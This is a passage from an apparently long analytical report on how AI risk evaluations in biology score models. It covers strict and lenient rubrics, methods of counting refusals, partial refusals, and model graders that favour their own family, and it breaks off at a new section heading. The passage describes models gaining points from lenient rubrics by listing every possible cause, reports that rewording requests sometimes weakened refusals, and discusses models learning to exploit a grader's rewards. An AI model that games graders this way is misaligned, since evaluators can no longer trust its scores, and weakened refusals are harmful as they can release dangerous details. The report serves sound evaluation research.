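The criteria can also be strict or lenient. Dev and colleagues report that the 48 questions in the earlier RAND study by Persaud and colleagues have between one and 22 criteria each. A question with one criterion is all-or-nothing, while missing one criterion on a question with 22 lowers the score for that question by less than five percentage points.

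Testers also have to decide how to combine scores from short and long rubrics. If a model meets the only criterion on one question and 11 of 22 on another, it scores 75% when each question counts equally and 52% when each criterion counts equally. Liu and colleagues count each LifeSciBench task equally.

Persaud and colleagues say they still have to address two problems in rubric design, the sequence of steps and the clarity of the wording. A checklist that covers only whether each step is present can't catch steps in the wrong order. For example, a protocol that adds yeast to broth and then sterilises the broth would kill the yeast, but it would get full marks unless a criterion required the right order.

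Testers can find some of these problems by trying out a rubric before they use it. In the bioinformatics course described by *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models*, the teaching staff set aside a quarter of the written submissions in two of the study's groups. Teaching assistants and GPT-4o both marked them with the same rubric, and the staff checked where the marks differed. Most revisions clarified ambiguous wording, and major changes were rare. One round of revision was often enough to fix most of the systematic errors.

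Revising a rubric or grader can be sensible, but it makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks, with an earlier product, deep research, on expert questions translated into several languages. OpenAI had made the grader stricter since testing deep research. It says deep research would score about 3% lower in each language with the new grader, but it left the old figures unchanged. The table therefore overstates deep research's performance relative to ChatGPT agent's.

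The note is easy to miss, but OpenAI did publish it and estimate the size of the change. Both systems are OpenAI's and were given the same test, so the company could easily have regraded the old answers if it had kept them, but another developer would not have had them.

A rubric can also become too rigid as models improve. In the same card, ChatGPT agent scored 91.4% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, while OpenAI's older o3 scored 95.4%. OpenAI checked the answers by hand and found cases where ChatGPT agent's more thorough research had exposed possible errors in the answer key, so some answers marked wrong may have been right. In biology, AISI's grader likewise marked down valid methods that were missing from its rubric.

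### Do answers that list everything score higher?

A model can exploit a lenient rubric by listing every possible cause of a problem. Suppose another model answers the PCR question like this:

> The annealing temperature may be too high or too low. The enzyme may be inactive, the machine may be faulty, the primers may be badly designed, or the DNA may be impure. You could test a range of annealing temperatures, replace all the reagents, check the DNA and include a reaction without DNA.

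A lenient grader could give this answer 10 of 12 points, or 83%. The answer mentions the right cause, proposes testing a range of temperatures, suggests checking the DNA and includes the extra reaction. It loses two points for failing to use the control, which had shown that the enzyme and the machine were fine. The original answer identified the cause and used the control, but it scored 67%.

There are two ways to fix this. The grader could require the answer to single out the high annealing temperature as the probable cause, which would reduce the score to 6 of 12, or 50%. The rubric could also include a forbidden criterion, such as a three-point penalty for blaming a cause the control rules out. With both changes, the answer would score 25%.

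The long list has some value, because a student who followed it would eventually test a lower temperature and get a result. In PCR that might take an afternoon. In an experiment where each attempt takes weeks, a list of ten causes would be much less useful than a correct diagnosis, especially to a novice who couldn't tell which were likely.

The published LifeSciBench example shows how this could happen in a real test. The question asks for the one or two most promising treatments, which target particular proteins on the tumour cells. But the rubric gives three points for each of five possible targets, and more for recommending two of them, NECTIN4 and HER3, along with a drug for each. An answer that gets everything else right but names only NECTIN4 and the matching drug scores 62% and fails, although the question allows a single recommendation. Naming both proteins and both drugs raises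 the score to 80%, and only an answer that mentions all five targets can get full marks.

The rubric rewards a model for mentioning more options than the question asks for, and the example has no penalty for extra suggestions. The rubric's writer may reasonably have wanted to see which options the model considered before choosing. Liu and colleagues say that LifeSciBench rubrics can penalise as well as reward, so other tasks may handle extra suggestions better.

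*BioMARS 2.0* subtracts two points for each unrelated procedure that a protocol develops, which would discourage padding with irrelevant experiments. It subtracts nothing for extra material related to the task, so an answer could cover every plausible approach to the right experiment without losing points.

OpenAI's length adjustment for health questions, described earlier, shows that the company takes the general problem seriously. No comparable measurement exists for laboratory troubleshooting, so it is unclear how many points a model could gain this way. The effect is probably larger when each criterion goes to the grader separately, as in the test by Sivakumar and colleagues. The grader then checks whether the answer contains one particular thing, so ten wrong things in the same answer don't lower the score unless another criterion covers them.

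Forbidden criteria also have drawbacks. Their writers have to anticipate the mistakes models will make, and a grader may be more biased towards its own model family when it judges forbidden content (see the next section).

### Three ways to count refusals

All these scoring rules assume that the model tries to answer. In risk tests it often doesn't, because developers train their models to decline dangerous requests. A separate filter can also block an answer before anyone sees it.

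If a model refuses a share r of the questions and has an average score of a on the rest, testers can calculate its overall score in three ways:

- Refusals count as wrong: (1 − r) × a
- Refusals are left out: a
- Refusals count as correct: (1 − r) × a + r

The highest and lowest results always differ by exactly r, the refusal rate.

In April 2026, SecureBio tested two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter off. One of the tests, World-Class Biology, has 96 questions about rare expert knowledge, each with a rubric of must-have and must-not-have criteria. SecureBio doesn't say in its description how these criteria combine into a score. An answer that met two of three must-have criteria and avoided the forbidden ones could earn 67% under partial credit or nothing under an all-or-nothing rule.

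The newer GPT-5.5 version scored 53.2% and refused 4.9% of the questions. GPT-5.4 and two versions of GPT-5.2 had higher scores on the questions they answered, but each refused about 16%. In the table, the refusal rates and the scores with refusals left out come from SecureBio, and the other two columns follow from the formulas:

| Model | Refused | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals count as correct |
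|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | about 16% | 53.1% | 63.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 16% | 48.0% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 16% | 47.2% | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.5, newer test version | 4.9% | 50.6% | 53.2% | 55.5% |

GPT-5.4 scores four points higher than the newer model if refusals are left out, more than eight points higher if they count as correct, and about two and a half points lower if they count as wrong. SecureBio's wording leaves some doubt about whether the newer model's 53.2% already counts refusals as wrong. If it does, the newer model would score 55.9% with refusals left out, and the order would still reverse when refusals count as wrong.

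SecureBio gives margins of ±1.0 points for GPT-5.4 and ±0.6 for the newer model, much smaller than the nine-point difference between GPT-5.4's two lower scores. The margins alone therefore make the comparison look more certain than it is.

SecureBio reports refusal rates well in the text. Its charts use a faint point for any model that refused more than 25% of a test. GPT-5.4 refused 16%, so it would appear as an ordinary point, even though that refusal rate is enough to change the ranking.

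The treatment of refusals also makes it harder to combine results from different testers. Reflection AI reported a score of 47.9% for Kimi K3 on the 96-question version of World-Class Biology. This is almost the same as GPT-5.4's score if refusals count as wrong, but nine points below GPT-5.4's score if they are left out. The two organisations may also have used different graders, so it is unclear which model did better.

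### Which questions a model refuses

Leaving out refusals skews the score unless the refused questions are about as hard as the others. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and a model that answered them all would get 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right, for a score of 60%. If it refuses 40 of the hard questions, it gets 44 of the remaining 60 right, or 73%. Counting refusals as wrong would give 44%, and counting them as correct would give 84%, so none of the three methods recovers the true 60%.

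Scores are hardest to compare when a model refuses most of a test. Claude Opus 4 scored higher than the newer GPT-5.5 version on SecureBio's test of human pathogens, but it refused more than 90% of the questions, and its score is based only on the rest. It also refused over half of the molecular biology test and scored higher than the GPT-5.5 version on the questions it answered. Neither test uses free-text answers, so refusals are a problem even on tests with fixed answer options.

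Human baselines can have a similar flaw, because SecureBio often gives its experts only some of the questions. On World-Class Biology, the newer GPT-5.5 version scored higher than every expert except one. That expert had answered only two of the 96 questions, so the score is weak evidence of how a person would do on the full test.

A fairer method would compare two models only on the questions that both answered. Developers usually publish one total for each test, so outsiders can't do this. Even if they could, the result might not apply to the questions that either model refused, which could be the most dangerous ones.

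### Refusing and answering anyway

With multiple-choice questions, a model usually either picks an option or doesn't. In a free-text answer, it may also explain the general idea but withhold the details, or say that it can't help and then help.

SecureBio saw this often with GPT-5.5. On one task in ABC-Bench, a set of computer-based biology tasks, the newer version partly or completely refused 23% of attempts, but it still typically submitted a partly correct answer. In ABLE, another set of tasks, the model would often decline the request and suggest a safer alternative, which sometimes contained much of what the original task had asked for.

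On one planning task, which a model graded with a rubric, every one of GPT-5.5's attempts contained a refusal, but many of the plans still met many of the criteria. SecureBio's "refusal-corrected" score excludes any attempt with a refusal statement, even if the rest of the answer earned points, so no attempts were left to score on this task.

SecureBio also reports uncorrected accuracy, and on three ABLE tasks this accuracy was higher than the share of attempts without a refusal. This can only happen if some refused attempts earned credit. For example, if 30% of attempts contained no refusal and the average score was 40%, refused attempts must have contributed at least 10 of those 40 percentage points.

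A test of what a model can do should grade the whole response, even if it contains a refusal. Whether the grader does so depends on its prompt. AISI's sample prompt, for instance, includes a "no answer" grade, which a grader might give after reading an opening apology, ignoring useful instructions further down.

People also find partial refusals hard to judge. In HarmBench, one of the sets of answers used by Dev and colleagues, three people marked each response to a harmful request as 0 or 1. The researchers added up the marks and treated totals of 1 or 2 as partial compliance. But these totals mean that the markers disagreed, and Dev and colleagues acknowledge that such cases may be more subjective.

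### Withheld details and strict rubrics

How much a partial refusal lowers a score also depends on how strict the rubric is. In long conversations with the GPT-5.5 versions, SecureBio's experts found that the models often gave high-level guidance on dangerous topics but left out the practical details. Such an answer might earn most of the points under a lenient rubric but very few under a strict one.

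Low scores under a strict rubric are hard to interpret when an answer is vague, like the PCR answer that recommended a lower temperature without giving a number. If a model gave a similar answer about a dangerous experiment, it might have been unable to supply the number, or it might have withheld it out of caution. The grader would see the same text and give the same low score in both cases.

The difference matters because refusals can fail. SecureBio didn't systematically test ways around the model's safeguards, but its experts found that rewording a request sometimes weakened a refusal. A person who found the right wording might get the missing number from a model that withheld it, but not from one that couldn't produce it.

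### How reports count refusals

Developers and outside testers use different rules, sometimes within a single report:

| Report | Test | Treatment of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card | ProtocolQA Open-Ended and TroubleshootingBench | Gives an unadjusted score and one that counts refusals as correct |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent card | BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias | Counts mistaken refusals as wrong |
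| SecureBio's GPT-5.5 assessment | World-Class Biology | Gives refusal rates and compares models with refusals left out |
| SecureBio's GPT-5.5 assessment | ABC-Bench | Shows results with refusals as zero and with refusals left out |
| SecureBio's GPT-5.5 assessment | ABLE | Gives uncorrected accuracy and a score that leaves out every attempt with a refusal |
| Scale AI and SecureBio's study of novices | Long virology task | Counts refusals as zero |

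Counting refusals as wrong comes closest to measuring how much help an ordinary user would get, provided that the refusals contain nothing useful. Counting them as correct gives a cautious upper limit on what the model knows, which helps a developer decide whether the model has crossed a safety threshold. But it is a poor way to rank models, because a model that refused every question would score 100%.

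The Astra card gives two scores for Astra on TroubleshootingBench: 48.4%, and 63.5% with refusals counted as correct. If the lower score counts refusals as wrong, Astra refused about 15% of the questions and scored about 57% on the rest. A developer that left refusals out of its own model's score would compare it with the 57%, and one that counted them as wrong would compare it with the 48.4%.

Developers can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to answer requests that the public version would refuse. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent card lists testing such a model among the methods it used, where relevant, to bring out the model's full abilities. Outside testers may have to test a version that still refuses, as SecureBio did.

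Models can also be tested with different filters. In a separate test of when models refuse, SecureBio warns that its refusal figures for GPT-5.4 include blocks by safety classifiers, which were off for the GPT-5.5 versions. If the same is true of World-Class Biology, part of the gap between 16% and 4.9% comes from this difference in setup. A developer that tests a helpful-only model could report a much higher score than one that tests its public model and counts refusals as wrong, even if the two models are equally capable in biology.

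## Whether graders favour their own model family

If a grader favours its own model family, it raises the scores of one developer's models but not those of its rivals, whereas strict rubrics and rules about refusals apply to every model that takes a test. The risk is greatest when developers use their own graders to mark their own models, as OpenAI did when it used GPT-4o to mark gpt-oss on ProtocolQA.

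Favouritism is hard to see in the scores themselves. Suppose a grader gives its own answers to a set of PCR questions an average of 80% and an unrelated model's answers 70%. The explanation depends on what experts would have given the same answers:

| Experts' mark for the grader's own answers | Experts' mark for the unrelated model's answers | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | The grader's own answers are better, and it marks both models correctly |
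| 70% | 60% | Its own answers are better, and it is 10 points too lenient with both models |
| 70% | 70% | It favours its own answers by 10 points |
| 60% | 60% | It is 10 points too lenient with both models and favours its own answers by another 10 |

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour its own answers, and family bias is its tendency to favour answers by other models from the same developer. Testers need some answers from those other models to measure family bias. GPT-4o did not write gpt-oss's answers, so family bias could have affected that comparison but self-preference could not.

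### How often graders pass their own failures

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, take the criteria that an answer really fails and count how often the grader passes them anyway. They then calculate

self-preference ratio = share of its own failed criteria that the grader wrongly passes ÷ average share it wrongly passes for unrelated models.

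A ratio of 1 means the grader passes its own failures as often as it passes other models' failures. A grader that is lenient with every model has a high share in both the numerator and the denominator, so leniency alone need not raise the ratio. Writing better answers doesn't raise it directly either, because the ratio ignores criteria that an answer meets. To measure family bias, Pombal and colleagues replace the grader's own failures with those of other models in its family.

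Twelve models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude families both wrote answers and graded them. In two of the three tests, IFEval and LiveCodeBench, a program can check every criterion. IFEval has 541 prompts with simple instructions, such as not using commas. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and the researchers turned each of 5,685 hidden software tests into a criterion. The third test, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and more than 48,000 criteria written by people.

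The most striking result is for GPT-5 on the code tests. Its own programs failed 337 tests, and as a grader it wrongly passed 128 of those failures (38%). It wrongly passed an average of 1.9% of failures by unrelated models, so its rate for its own failures was about 20 times as high (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 24.6).

Yet GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader on these tests, with 97% of its verdicts correct. GPT-5 rarely fails a test, so its 128 mistakes about its own code were only about 0.2% of its verdicts and barely affected its overall accuracy. A developer that checked a grader's overall accuracy against experts could easily miss a bias like this.

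The effect on a score depends on how many criteria the model fails, so a bias that barely changes scores on an easy test could matter on a harder one. Here, 128 wrongly passed tests would add just over two percentage points to GPT-5's pass rate. On a harder test where models failed half the criteria, a grader with the same error rates would add 19 points to its own score and about one point to an unrelated model's. The error rates could be quite different on another test.

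Most graders had much lower ratios than GPT-5:

| Grader | Accuracy on code | Ratio on code | Ratio on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 1.7 | 0.90 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.8 | 1.12 |

The two OpenAI models also favoured each other on code. GPT-5's ratio for GPT-oss-120B was 11.9. GPT-oss-120B's ratio for GPT-5 was 9.0, so it graded GPT-5's failures more leniently than its own.

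On IFEval, 11 of the 12 self-preference ratios were above 1, but most were so close to 1 that chance could explain them. GPT-5's was 1.47, based on only 32 failures. Asking GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reason more before each verdict didn't reduce their self-preference on this test. Graders favoured their own answers much more when they compared two answers than when they marked criteria. Marking one criterion at a time, as many newer tests do, produced slightly more self-preference than marking the whole list at once.

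### Are a strong model's mistakes just harder to spot?

GPT-5's failures could be harder to spot than those of a weaker model, whose program might not run. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped answers by how accurately all 12 graders had judged them, then recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio was 13.7, 14.7, 7.4 and 0 in the four groups they highlight, ordered from hardest to easiest. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell from 6.0 overall to 1.1 in the hardest of these groups, so difficulty may explain more of its apparent bias than of GPT-5's.

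They also compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only the code tests that both had failed. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12.3 times as often as Qwen 3 235B's. Without the restriction to shared failures, the figures were 6.2 and 19.1. The confidence intervals are wide, but test difficulty seems to explain only part of GPT-5's leniency towards its own code.

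### Medical answers marked by criteria

HealthBench is closer to a biology risk test because its graders judge free-text answers about technical subjects. No program can determine the correct verdicts, so Pombal and colleagues treated the majority vote of five models, one from each family, as correct. The ratios on this test therefore reflect a grader's disagreements with other models, which may differ from its disagreements with doctors.

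GPT-5 wrongly passed 8.3% of the criteria it had failed itself and 5.4% of those that unrelated models had failed, a ratio of 1.54. Both Llama graders and both Claude graders had ratios below 1, although Claude Sonnet 4.5's was not clearly different from 1. GPT-oss-120B appeared unbiased, with a ratio of 1.00, but it was also one of the five models in the vote. When the researchers left its family out of the vote, its ratio rose to 1.26 and GPT-5's rose to 1.67.

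A grader with a low ratio can still be inaccurate. Gemma 3 4B's ratio was only 1.16, but it wrongly passed 56% of its own failures and 48% of other models' failures.

The bias also varied with the type of criterion and the subject of the conversation. A grader that favours its own answers may overlook faults that a negative criterion should penalise. Self-preference was only slightly stronger on negative criteria, raising the odds of an unduly favourable verdict by an extra 8%. This is weak evidence that the forbidden criteria in World-Class Biology are a particular concern. Self-preference was much stronger in conversations that tested communication, where the extra odds were about 6.5 times as high, although the interval runs from roughly 1.1 to 38. It was also stronger in conversations about emergency referrals and global health.

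Using several graders reduced the bias on the code tests. When one model from each of the five families voted on every criterion, the ratio for GPT-5's answers fell from 20.2 to 4.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 1.8 to 1.3. Voting didn't remove the bias, partly because graders from different families sometimes made the same mistake. On IFEval, none of the reductions was statistically significant.

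### How the grader changes GPT-5's lead over Claude

For anyone comparing two developers, the effect on the gap between their scores is more useful than the ratio. Pombal and colleagues provide the necessary figures for HealthBench. For each grader and each model, they calculate an offset:

offset = (grader's score for the model − reference score) − the grader's average difference from the reference across all models.

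Subtracting the average removes the grader's general leniency. An offset of +4.63, for example, means the grader scores a model 4.63 points higher than the grader's general leniency would explain.

One model's lead over another under a particular grader equals their lead in the reference scores, plus the first model's offset, minus the second's. The panel of five models gave GPT-5 a reference score of 71.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 53.8, a lead of 17.4 points.

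| Grader | Offset for GPT-5 | Offset for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Change in GPT-5's lead | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +4.63 | +2.01 | +2.62 | about 20.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.87 | +1.52 | +0.35 | about 17.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −7.52 | +0.27 | −7.79 | about 9.6 |

GPT-5's lead is about 2.3 points larger when GPT-5 is the grader than when Claude Sonnet 4.5 is, but 10.4 points larger than when the grader is Gemma 3 27B, which belongs to neither model's family. GPT-5's lead in the reference scores is 17.4 points whichever model is grading, so it cancels in these comparisons. Both differences would stay the same even if the panel of five had misjudged both models.

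Gemma's negative offset for GPT-5 probably comes from its high false-pass rate rather than a bias against GPT-5 in particular. Gemma wrongly passed about 34% of the criteria that unrelated models failed, compared with 5% for GPT-5 and 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A high false-pass rate shrinks the gap between a strong model and a weaker one. The other Gemma, Llama and Qwen graders also gave GPT-5 negative offsets, as did GPT-oss-120B, which is from GPT-5's family.

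Replacing GPT-5 with Gemma as the grader to avoid favouritism would therefore remove a fairly small bias but introduce a larger error, so an unrelated grader is a fair choice only if it is also accurate.

### Estimating self-preference and family bias separately

The regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, introduced earlier, separates the two kinds of favouritism by giving each its own term. In a simplified form,

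grader's score = baseline + grader's leniency + slope × human score + self-preference + family bias + noise.

The self-preference term is zero unless the grader wrote the answer, and the family term is zero unless another model from the grader's family wrote it.

Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts. Three trained people marked each answer on aspects such as completeness and factual accuracy, and the nine models marked the same answers. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated themselves, older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated itself. GPT and Claude graders also favoured other models from their own family, but Llama and Mistral graders did not.

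These effects were small, but so were the differences between models. Most scores fell between 0.90 and 1, and GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores differed by only about 0.02, so a small bias was enough to affect which model came first. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their individual results are mainly of historical interest.

The regression assumes that graders score answers the way people do, apart from the bias it is trying to measure. If a grader scores numbered lists higher than people do, and also writes many of them, this will show up in the regression as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked this for answer length and found that it made almost no difference, but they couldn't check every feature of style.

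### Comparing graders on the same family's answers

*Who Judges Matters* uses a different method, which doesn't need a correct score for every answer. Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 graders compared answers from the four families in pairs. Every family graded every pairing in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements. No grader marked its own answers, so the results reflect family bias rather than a grader's preference for its own writing.

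Comparing the credit a grader gives its own family with the credit it gives other families confuses quality with bias, because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. Qwen graders look very biased on this comparison. They gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the available credit and the other families an average of 46.0%. Yi graders look fair, with 49.7% for their own family and about 50.1% for the rest.

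Comparing different graders on the same family's answers avoids the problem. Qwen's answers scored 54.4% with graders from the other three families, and Yi's scored 42.1%, so both families scored 7.6 percentage points higher with their own graders. Yi's graders had seemed fair only because Yi's answers were weaker. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, and all four differences were statistically significant.

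The graders also picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. These pairs counted as ties, which may have hidden some real family bias. Two people also judged 400 of the pairs, and the estimated bias hardly changed when the analysis included the verdicts they agreed on.

All the models were fairly old and open-weight, and the prompts were general ones. A newer study tests recent models on medicine.

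### Eight recent graders on medical questions

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 620 real questions from US doctors to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model then graded all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. The models scored each answer from 0 to 5 on five broad criteria, such as accuracy and clinical utility, and ranked the answers from best to worst.

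The main measure again uses the same answer and changes the grader:

rank bias = average rank from the seven other graders − rank from the grader that wrote the answer.

A positive result means that the grader ranked its own answer closer to first place (rank 1) than the other graders did. The average was 1.22 places, and all eight graders showed some bias towards their own answers.

| Grader | Rank bias, in places | Score bias, on a scale of 0 to 5 |
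|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 |

A grader that marks its own answers down can still favour them over other models' answers. Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other graders did, but it ranked them above 93.7% of their competitors, so it probably marked other models' answers down even more. If a developer used Terra to grade both its own model and a rival's, the rival could still be at a disadvantage.

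Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers about one place higher than the other graders did. That was about the most it could raise them, because the other graders already placed them second on average. It might have shown a larger bias if its answers had been worse.

Hiding the writers' names doesn't remove the bias, because graders showed it when the names were hidden. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names for 200 of the questions, the bias fell by only 0.09 places. Removing the five criteria for 100 questions also made little difference. Graders ranked their own family's two answers, taken together, 1.27 places higher than outside graders did. One of those two answers is the grader's own, so this figure doesn't separate family bias from self-preference.

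The same models also played doctors in 200 simulated consultations. Self-preference was smaller there, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the graders saw.

Ansari and colleagues found that Sol gave its own answers an average score of about 1.7, while the other graders gave them about 4.7. Doctors have not finished checking the answers, which is a serious limitation because they might conclude that Sol's scores were closer to the truth.

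### Graders that mark themselves down

The strongest evidence that not all models favour their own answers comes from *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 models to 100 everyday prompts. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with others whose scores were within 0.25 points on a 10-point scale.

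Yang and colleagues measured self-preference as how often a model chose its own answer in both possible orders, minus how often it consistently chose a given answer when neither was its own. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured other models and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference, at about 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, at −23 points, and Llama 3.3 70B scored −15.

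Some of the negative results are hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 chose its own answer in both orders less than 1% of the time, but when neither answer was its own, it chose a given one in both orders only about 10% of the time. Either answer could be the consistent choice, so it chose consistently in only about a fifth of those comparisons. In the rest, it may have followed the order of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's result is clearer. It chose its own answer in both orders 19% of the time, compared with 42% for a given answer when neither was its own. This result still depends on GPT-5 and Gemini having matched the answers fairly. If they overrated Claude's answers, Claude may have been right to prefer the alternatives.

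Results for the same model or family can also change between studies. Llama 4 graders were stricter with their own medical answers than with other models', but more lenient with their own code. Llama 3.1 graders favoured their family in head-to-head comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself on code. On HealthBench, its ratio was below 1, but its offset for itself was +1.52. These measures can differ because the ratio counts only failed criteria that the grader passes, whereas the score also depends on met criteria that it wrongly fails. Claude may have wrongly failed fewer criteria in its own answers.

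It is also unclear whether stronger models are fairer graders. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared the win rate a grader gave its own answers with the win rate a panel of three other models gave them. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model they tested overrated its own answers by 41.7 percentage points, while a version 28 times larger overrated its own by 2.1. But Yang and colleagues often found more self-preference in capable models, and GPT-5 was both the most accurate grader of code and by far the most biased.

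In these studies, favouritism is common enough to check for, but too variable to correct by deducting a standard amount from scores. A developer would have to measure it for the particular grader and type of answer.

### Possible causes

A grader may prefer text written in a style like its own. In Pombal and colleagues' study, nine open-weight graders tried to identify their own answers. On code, their combined self-preference ratio was 1.88 for answers they recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. This is only a correlation, and a third factor could make an answer both easier to recognise and harder to judge.

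Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence by having another model rewrite two models' answers in the same lively style, with little change to the content. Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. Style therefore seems to account for much of the bias in that case, although the models were older and the prompts were general. A terse laboratory protocol may show less of its writer's style than an essay.

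Graders may favour their own family's answers because the text is familiar, even when they aren't told who wrote it. In *Who Judges Matters*, the four families predicted text from their own family more easily, giving each token roughly twice the probability on average. Controlling for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. That figure doesn't measure how much of the bias familiarity causes, because more predictable text might also be better. Familiarity also fits the medical study's finding that revealing names had a small effect.

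**Shared errors.** A model that has learned a false claim may repeat it in an answer and then accept it as a grader. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that the PCR annealing temperature should be well above the primers' melting temperature. It would recommend 68 °C to the student with the tomato DNA and, without a rubric giving the right range, would mark that advice as correct. A grader from another family might mark it as incorrect.

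This could explain much of GPT-5's result on code, because a model that misunderstands a problem when solving it will probably misunderstand it again when grading the solution. Comparing two models' programs on tests that both failed controls for difficulty, but only one of the programs contains GPT-5's own mistake. None of these experiments separates a shared error from a preference for familiar code. This matters for a biology test because rewriting an answer in a neutral style would not remove a shared error, whereas a better rubric could catch it.

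**Training on the grader's text.** Developers sometimes train a new model on text written by another model. Pombal and colleagues cite research in which graders favoured models trained on the graders' own output. A model from a different company could benefit from this, so the developer's name doesn't always show which models are related. Chen and colleagues found that training two different models on the same data reduced self-preference in both, possibly because the models began to write alike.

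Developers can also use their own model graders during training, rewarding a new model for answers that score well. If the same grader later marks a risk test, the new model may have learned to write answers that grader scores highly. This would be a kind of family bias, but it could arise without any similarity in writing style. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make models better at exploiting such rewards, but no study described in this section, including theirs, tests this.

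If a developer tries out a new rubric on its own model's answers and adds every valid method it finds, the rubric will recognise the methods that model tends to use. A rival's equally good method may lose points because the rubric doesn't list it, as happened with unlisted methods in AISI's test. None of these studies measures how much this favours the developer's own models.

Changing the grader wouldn't fix a one-sided rubric, because even an unrelated grader would have to follow it. Testers could reduce the problem by refining the rubric on answers from several model families. An accurate grader from another family should help more with bias that comes from style or shared errors.

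### Do these results apply to biology and chemistry?

None of the six studies of favouritism described here uses answers from a biology or chemistry risk test. The closest evidence comes from Sivakumar and colleagues, who regraded answers to 20 harmless laboratory tasks. Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Terra was 5.8 points wider when Opus graded than when Terra did. Self-preference could explain this, but so could Opus's tendency to add more points to stronger answers, and 20 tasks are too few to tell these explanations apart.

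There are good reasons to expect a similar bias in a risk test. HealthBench has technical free-text answers and both positive and negative criteria, like several of the biology tests. The recent medical study also includes Terra, the main grader in BenchBench-Protocol. In that study, average rank bias varied much more between graders, from 0.32 to 2.94 places, than between specialties, from 0.91 in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine. So the bias may persist in laboratory biology.

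But self-preference may be weaker in biology and chemistry risk tests. The graders in the medical study ranked eight answers side by side, and Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference in head-to-head comparisons than in marking by criteria. The medical criteria were also broad, and graders have more room to favour a familiar answer when they judge its clinical utility than when they check whether it gives a temperature between 53 and 55 °C. In HealthBench, self-preference was strongest in conversations about communication, which matters less in a laboratory protocol.

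GPT-5 showed its largest bias on code tests with objectively correct results, so specific criteria don't guarantee fairness. Bias may depend on how much the grader has to work out for itself. To mark the code, a grader had to judge whether a program would work. On IFEval, it only had to check whether answers followed simple instructions, and most graders had ratios close to 1. A biology rubric that states the right answer should be more like IFEval, while a criterion such as "the protocol would work" is more like the code tests. This is a guess from two benchmarks, but developers could test it by having graders from several families mark the same laboratory answers under both kinds of rubric.

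For chemistry, the case is weaker still, since none of the six studies tests answers about laboratory chemistry.

If the bonus that GPT-5 gave itself on HealthBench carried over, it would be about 4.6 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 12 points above OpenAI's threshold on TroubleshootingBench and more than eight below it on ProtocolQA, even with refusals counted as correct. A bonus of that size would not have moved Astra across either threshold, assuming the experts' answers were marked fairly. But it could easily change the order of two developers' models. On World-Class Biology, four of the models in Reflection AI's comparison were within one point of each other.

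## Ways to make scores comparable, and their limits

Testers have several methods for removing the errors described so far, but none removes all of them, and those that come closest take a lot of experts' time.

This section compares the remedies using the invented developers A and B from an earlier section, whose models both deserve 60 points. A's grader adds 8 points to every score and another 5 to A's own model. B's grader subtracts 4 points from every score but adds 2 to B's own model. When each developer uses its own grader, A reports 73 and B reports 58, so A's model appears to be 15 points ahead even though the two deserve the same score.

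### One grader for every model

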